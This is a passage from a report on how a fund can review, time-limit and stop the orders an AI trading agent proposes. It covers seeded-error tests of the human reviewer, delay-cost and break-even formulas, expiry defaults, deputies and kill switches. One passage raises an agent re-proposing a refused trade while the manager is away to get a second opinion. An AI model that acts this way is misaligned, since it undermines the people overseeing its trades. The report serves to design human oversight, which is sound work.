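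The evidence supports the paper on execution, and on any queue that leaves a reviewer only seconds for each order. The evidence on slow decisions is less clear. The lending experiment shows that people can correct a good algorithm when they have time and a useful clue. But Yan's participants had few decisions to make and still approved many bad ones, and the German bankers had the final say but didn't raise the average quality. None of these experiments tested whether portfolio managers catch known mistakes in an agent's orders. A fund can reasonably claim that six minutes is enough time to catch a mistake, but it can't assume that its own reviewer will catch it.

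The paper's alternative can also fail, because an agent that treats a false headline as true may not classify it as ambiguous. The fund shouldn't rely on the agent's judgement or its confidence scores to decide which orders a person sees.

### Measuring the reviewer with seeded errors

A fund can find out how many mistakes its portfolio manager catches by mixing faulty test orders with the real ones on the review screen. The risk manager creates the test orders in a separate system that has no access to the broker, and any that the portfolio manager approves go to a simulator. The broker connection should also reject any order that the live trading system didn't create. Test orders must stay out of the fund's positions and running totals, or a fake purchase could cause the software to hold back a real one.

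The reviewer should know that the fund tests her with faulty orders, but not when. These orders should cite real articles, because she could expose an invented article by searching for it. For instance, the risk manager could attach last month's story about a contract to a new order.

Suppose she catches 30 of 50 seeded errors in a quarter. Her measured rate is 60%, but luck affects a sample this small. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a range for a measured rate p from n tests:

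(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, and the range here is about 46% to 72%. If she caught 120 of 200, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

The range affects the fund's estimate of its losses. Suppose six of the 1,200 real orders she reviews in a quarter contain serious mistakes, and each would cost $500,000. At a catch rate of 72%, the expected loss from the mistakes she misses is about $840,000. At 46%, it is about $1.6 million, which is the figure a cautious fund would plan for.

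Results for each type of mistake are more useful than the total. Given ten errors of each type, a portfolio manager might catch all ten extra zeros, seven wrong companies, six breaches of the mandate, four old stories and three purchases that repeat an existing bet. Ten tests are too few for precise rates (three out of ten could mean a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%), but they show which types of mistake to look at first.

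The fund should count the sound orders a portfolio manager rejects as well as the errors she catches, because a reviewer who refused every order would catch every error but would also stop the fund from trading.

The tests probably overstate how well the reviewer catches errors. With fifty seeded errors among 1,200 real orders, she sees an error almost every day, while real ones come about every ten days. Anthropic could limit its test to one dangerous command per person because it had 1,053 people. A fund with one reviewer can't do that, but it can space the tests unevenly and place some after long runs of good orders. The seeded errors may also keep her alert, which is a good reason to continue the tests after the first quarter.

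Finally, the fund should run the same 50 orders through its software. If a filter on publication dates catches nine of the ten old stories and the portfolio manager catches four, the filter should take over that check. She can then spend most of her 60 seconds checking whether the contract is real.

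## Handling an order while it waits for approval

During the portfolio manager's six minutes of checks, other traders act on the same news and the order's expected gain shrinks. A fund can estimate what this delay costs and compare it with the losses her review prevents. It also has to decide beforehand what its software does with an order if she doesn't answer.

### What a ten-minute wait costs

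If the expected gain fades at a steady rate, an order that waits loses this much:

value lost = expected gain × (1 − 2^(−wait / half-life))

Suppose the agent wants to buy $10 million of stock and this time expects a gain of 1.5%, or $150,000 before trading costs. The portfolio manager takes four minutes to notice the request and six to review it. The table shows the cost of this ten-minute wait and of longer waits for a fast signal, with a half-life of one hour, and a slow signal, with a half-life of 390 minutes (one US trading day).

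| Wait | Fast signal | Slow signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $16,400 | $2,600 |
| 30 minutes | $43,900 | $7,800 |
| 120 minutes | $112,500 | $28,800 |

Ten minutes may be optimistic. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) uses 30 minutes as its reference wait when an agent needs a person's approval, partly because people take tens of minutes to answer email. A portfolio manager at her desk should be quicker, but the fund has to measure how long she takes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses approval latency as evidence of whether human approval works, and time to acknowledgment as evidence of how well a person takes over from an agent. The fund can record both. If most of the wait passes before she opens the request, a louder alert will save more money than a shorter review.

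A trading signal may not decay steadily. *Explicit Signal-Adaptive Sequential Optimal Execution Quotes* (2026) models one signal that shrinks by about 1% per unit of time, which gives a half-life of about 69 units, and another that strengthens for the first ten units before fading. A short wait for approval would not weaken the second signal.

A short delay barely affects some strategies. In *Generative AI for Stock Selection* (2026), the main AI-assisted stock-picking strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.65 with the standard one-day lag, 1.56 with a two-day lag and 0.95 with a five-day lag. A ten-minute delay would hardly matter for that strategy. A simpler strategy in the paper did better with a ten-day lag than with a five-day lag, so performance does not always decline steadily as the lag grows. For headlines about large companies, by contrast, the evidence suggests a half-life that could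 be well under an hour.

### When approval pays for itself

Suppose a fraction p of the agent's orders contain a serious error. The portfolio manager catches a fraction c of those errors, each one she catches saves L, and waiting costs D per order. Over 1,000 orders, approval costs 1,000 × D and saves 1,000 × p × c × L. The two are equal at this error rate:

break-even error rate = D / (c × L)

All the inputs here are assumptions. The catch rate, c, is 60%, as in the earlier example of seeded errors. A bad order loses $500,000 when the price reverses by 5%, plus $126,000 for trading in and out, which is twice the $63,000 market impact estimated earlier for an order worth a tenth of a day's volume. This makes L $626,000 and c × L $375,600. Approval is worthwhile if more than about 4.4% of orders are seriously wrong on the fast signal, or about 0.7% on the slow one.

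In the earlier invented example, the fund's portfolio manager found three mistakes in 700 large orders and 20 in 200 weakly sourced ones. If she catches 60% of mistakes, the true mistake rates are about 0.7% and 17%. At those rates, reviewing the large orders would roughly break even on the slow signal and lose money on the fast one, while reviewing the weakly sourced orders would make money on both.

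The break-even rate hardly depends on the size of the order, because doubling the order roughly doubles both the cost of waiting and the loss from an error. A size threshold makes sense mainly because the reviewer's time costs the same for every order. If her time is worth $500 an hour, a six-minute review costs $50. That is trivial for a $10 million order, but for a $50,000 order on the slow signal, it raises the break-even rate from about 0.9% to about 4%.

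The formula also leaves out wrongly refused trades. A sound $10 million order earns only $24,000 after $126,000 of trading costs, so refusing 2% of sound orders would add about $480 to the cost of each review. Rare extreme losses matter more, and they favour requiring approval. If one order in 2,000 contained an error that lost the entire $10 million, a 60% chance of catching it would be worth $3,000 per order, more than the ten-minute wait costs on the slow signal.

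Another simplification is that the fund buys everything the moment she approves. In practice this purchase would take all day, so if the signal decays quickly, the fund would have to buy less or buy faster. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) finds that the faster a signal decays, the more market impact a fund should accept. A fund that buys faster to make up for a slow approval therefore incurs extra market impact on top of the profit it lost while waiting.

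### Twenty orders at once

If a major headline produces 20 held orders at once and each review takes six minutes, the last order waits 114 minutes before its review starts. By the time the portfolio manager decides on it, a fast signal has lost 75% of its value. If all 20 orders are equally valuable, the fund loses about 48% of their combined expected gain on the fast signal and 10% on the slow one. A second reviewer would cut the last order's wait to 54 minutes.

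The fund can also change which orders it reviews first. At first, the fast $10 million order loses about $1,700 a minute and the slow one about $270. If both arrive together, the pair loses about $13,200 in gains if the fast one is reviewed first, and $21,000 if the slow one is. But a false headline can look like the most urgent news of the day, so urgency justifies reviewing an order sooner but not spending less time on it.

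The agent can keep working while its orders wait for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that notifies the agent that a request is pending and lets it continue with other tasks. A trading agent that continues this way might propose the same purchase again or spend the cash that the first order needs. The fund's software should therefore count a waiting order against the fund's cash and position limits as soon as it holds the order for approval.

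### Choices for a waiting order

| Choice | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Let it expire unsent | Silence never causes a trade | The fund misses sound trades |
| Release a small part | The fund captures some of the gain | Nobody has reviewed that part |
| Re-price and re-check on approval | The fund doesn't trade on old facts | The order keeps coming back for approval |
| Pass it to a deputy | Somebody decides in time | The deputy knows less about the fund |
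| Trade under limits approved in advance | There is no wait | Nobody judges the particular story |

**Expiry.** An order should expire when its remaining gain no longer covers the cost of trading, which happens after half-life × log₂(expected gain / trading cost). With a gain of $150,000 and costs of $126,000, the fast order expires after about 15 minutes and the slow one after about 98. The result is sensitive to the cost estimate. If the fund pays only $42,000 each way ($84,000 in total), the lower estimate from the earlier example, the fast order expires after about 50 minutes.

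Expiry also limits how much money the fund can lose to a slow reviewer. If orders didn't expire, the last fast order in the queue could go out after two hours, when it would cost $126,000 to trade for a remaining expected gain of $37,500. When an order expires, the fund gives up at most the $24,000 that the trade would have earned after costs.

**Partial release.** The fund could send $2 million of the order immediately and hold the other $8 million, since its software sends $2 million orders automatically. This saves a fifth of the delay cost, about $3,300 on the fast signal. Partial release also reduces the potential loss, but the break-even error rate for the $2 million is nearly the same as for the full order. It therefore suits orders whose error rate is known to be low and is a poor choice for an order based on a story from one anonymous post.

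The released part must count toward the fund's cumulative limits. Otherwise ten waiting orders could put $20 million into the market without review. An order above the $25 million hard block shouldn't qualify for partial release, because that would be the slicing that ESMA rules out.

**Re-pricing and re-checking.** *Agent-First Tool API* describes a system that stores the whole request when it asks for approval and later carries out exactly that request. This prevents the agent from changing a $10 million purchase into a $20 million one after the portfolio manager approves it. But the stored price and facts go out of date. It is safer to keep the company, whether to buy or sell, and the maximum size fixed, and have software recalculate everything else when the portfolio manager approves.

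Suppose the stock cost $50.00 when the agent proposed the trade. The expected gain is 75 cents a share and the costs of buying and selling total 63 cents, so the trade is worthwhile only if the price is below about $50.12 when the purchase starts. If the price is $50.40 when she approves, the software should refuse to send the order. If the price has fallen to $49.00, the software should request her approval again, because a sharp fall after supposedly good news may mean that the news is wrong. It should also check for a trading halt, a correction to the news story, and any change in the fund's position.

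A smaller order may still make sense. For a long-lasting signal, *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* sets the best order size at the point where market impact equals two-thirds of the expected gain. Under the square-root rule, that size is proportional to the square of the expected gain, so an order that has lost half its expected gain should shrink to a quarter of its size. Software can make that reduction without a new approval if the original approval was for "up to" $10 million.

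If the facts have changed enough to need a new decision, the screen should show the approver only what is different. The order should expire rather than return to her a second time, or she could spend the morning reviewing the same order as the price moves.

**Limits approved in advance.** When a signal loses its value quickly, the portfolio manager may do better to decide before the news arrives. Each morning she could let the agent buy up to $3 million of stock in any of 12 large companies, and $9 million in total, until the market closes. She could require that each trade be based on a company release or regulatory filing, and that the price be within 0.5% of its level before the news. If the agent bought the full $9 million and every purchase lost 5%, the fund would lose $450,000, a risk she would have accepted when she had time to consider it.

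She doesn't see the particular story, so these limits won't stop the agent from misreading a genuine filing. They suit groups of orders whose measured error rate is below the break-even rate, where she can watch the results as a whole. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* suggests that, for some strategies, managers can compare total trading costs with the strength and decay of the signal instead of examining every trade. That comparison would reveal a strategy that trades too expensively, but not a single purchase of the wrong company.

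### When nobody answers

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, gives each approval request a deadline and a "safe default" that applies when the deadline passes. Each firm has to decide what is safe for its own orders.

An unreviewed $10 million order earns $24,000 after costs if it is sound and loses $626,000 if it is wrong, so it makes money on average when the error rate is below about 3.7%. The large orders in the fund's records have an estimated error rate of 0.7%, which supports sending the order.

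But that estimate rests on three mistakes found by a reviewer who may have missed others, and the $24,000 disappears if trading costs are a fifth higher than expected. Anyone who learned that unanswered orders go out could also time a false story for when the portfolio manager is at lunch. Letting an order expire costs the fund a small, known amount, so expiry is the safest default for any order that adds risk. If a fund wants certain orders to go out without an answer, it should put them under limits approved in advance, so that the portfolio manager has at least chosen the conditions.

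### Orders that reduce risk

Letting an order expire is less obviously safe when the agent wants to sell something the fund already owns. Suppose the fund holds $15 million of a company's shares and a report accuses the company of fraud. If the report is true, the shares will lose 20% of their value, or $3 million, with half of the remaining loss occurring each hour, so waiting ten minutes to sell costs about $327,000. If the report is false, selling after a 5% fall costs the fund $750,000 once the price recovers.

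The simple break-even formula is inaccurate here because it counts the cost of delay for every order, although waiting costs nothing when the report is false. The exact formula is D / (D + c × L), which gives 4.2% instead of 4.4% for the earlier purchase on the fast signal. With a 60% catch rate, holding this sale for approval saves money only if more than about 42% of such reports are false. Regulatory filings are false far less often than that, but anonymous posts may not be.

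The fund could therefore let the agent sell at once on a filing but require approval for a sale based on an unsourced claim. Exempting all sales from approval would be a mistake, because the language models that Wang and Saxena tested usually sold their whole position on an unsourced accusation. For reports that fall between these two, the portfolio manager might let the agent sell a third of the position immediately while she reviews the rest.

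Software also has to confirm that the sale reduces risk. For example, if the fund owns a put option on a share index, which gains value when the market falls, selling it removes protection even though the fund owns less afterwards.

### Nights and absences

If the agent proposes at 2 a.m. to buy US shares, quick approval usually gains the fund little. Tests by Dehkordi and colleagues suggest that the price will probably reflect the news by the time the market opens. The fund can let the order expire and have the agent make a new proposal at the opening price.

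Futures and cryptocurrencies trade through the night, so the fund needs either a reviewer who is awake or a small overnight budget. A budget of $500,000 would limit the loss from a 5% reversal to $25,000. Even with a small budget, firms under RTS 6 must have people monitor their trading overnight. The European Commission also requires them to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours.

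During the day, software can pass a request to a deputy if the portfolio manager hasn't opened it within five minutes. The deputy would finish a six-minute review at minute 11, when the fast order has lost about $17,900. Waiting half an hour for the portfolio manager would cost $43,900. The deputy needs to see the same screen, know the client's mandate, and have formal authority to refuse. The software should also show any earlier refusal, so that an agent can't get a second opinion by proposing the trade again when the portfolio manager is out.

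A fund that names a deputy to approve orders should also test that person. At Citigroup in 2022, the desk covering for the usual monitoring team didn't escalate the alerts. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for unavailable staff and to test their continuity arrangements every year. A fund could run this test by sending the deputy a seeded error while the portfolio manager is on holiday. If neither the portfolio manager nor the deputy responds to an order, it should expire.

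### When to use the kill function

If the portfolio manager doubts one order, she can refuse it. The kill function is for a system that may be out of control, such as one that repeats orders, trades securities outside its list or continues after a refusal. ESMA expects the kill function to work on any subset of a firm's orders, so the fund can cancel one agent's orders and leave the rest alone.

Cancelling orders and stopping an agent are separate actions. Under RTS 6, the kill function has to cover only orders already sent to trading venues, so somebody could still approve an order left in the fund's own approval queue. The PRA (2018) also expects the firms it supervises to have controls that stop trading or block access, and to require a person to act before trading can restart. A fund should cancel open orders, block new ones and empty the approval queue.

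Pausing an agent may not cancel its open orders either. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing its agent before release, warns that pausing an automation or turning approvals back on stops new instructions but leaves submitted orders in place. On Fusion, Bitpanda's platform for active traders, customers can cancel open orders through the AI or the dashboard. The dashboard is the better choice if the AI has gone wrong. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) lets a trading venue delete a member firm's orders at the firm's request if the firm can't delete them itself for technical reasons.

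None of this closes the positions the fund already holds. Suppose the agent is buying $10 million of one engineering company and short-selling $10 million of a rival (selling borrowed shares) to protect the fund against a general market fall. When the risk manager uses the kill function, the purchase is complete but the agent has sold only $3 million of the rival. The fund now has $7 million of unintended exposure, and if both stocks fall 3% with the market, it loses $210,000. The kill function may also cancel standing orders to sell a holding if its price drops too far.

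The PRA therefore expects firms to set out beforehand what happens to outstanding orders, who may restart trading and how quickly the controls work. Someone also has to compare the fund's records with the broker's to establish what the fund owns, then decide whether to keep, hedge or sell each position. Selling everything at once could cost more than the original mistake, because urgent selling itself pushes prices down. A person, or a separate system that the fault hasn't affected, has to place the closing trades, which must still pass the fund's hard blocks.
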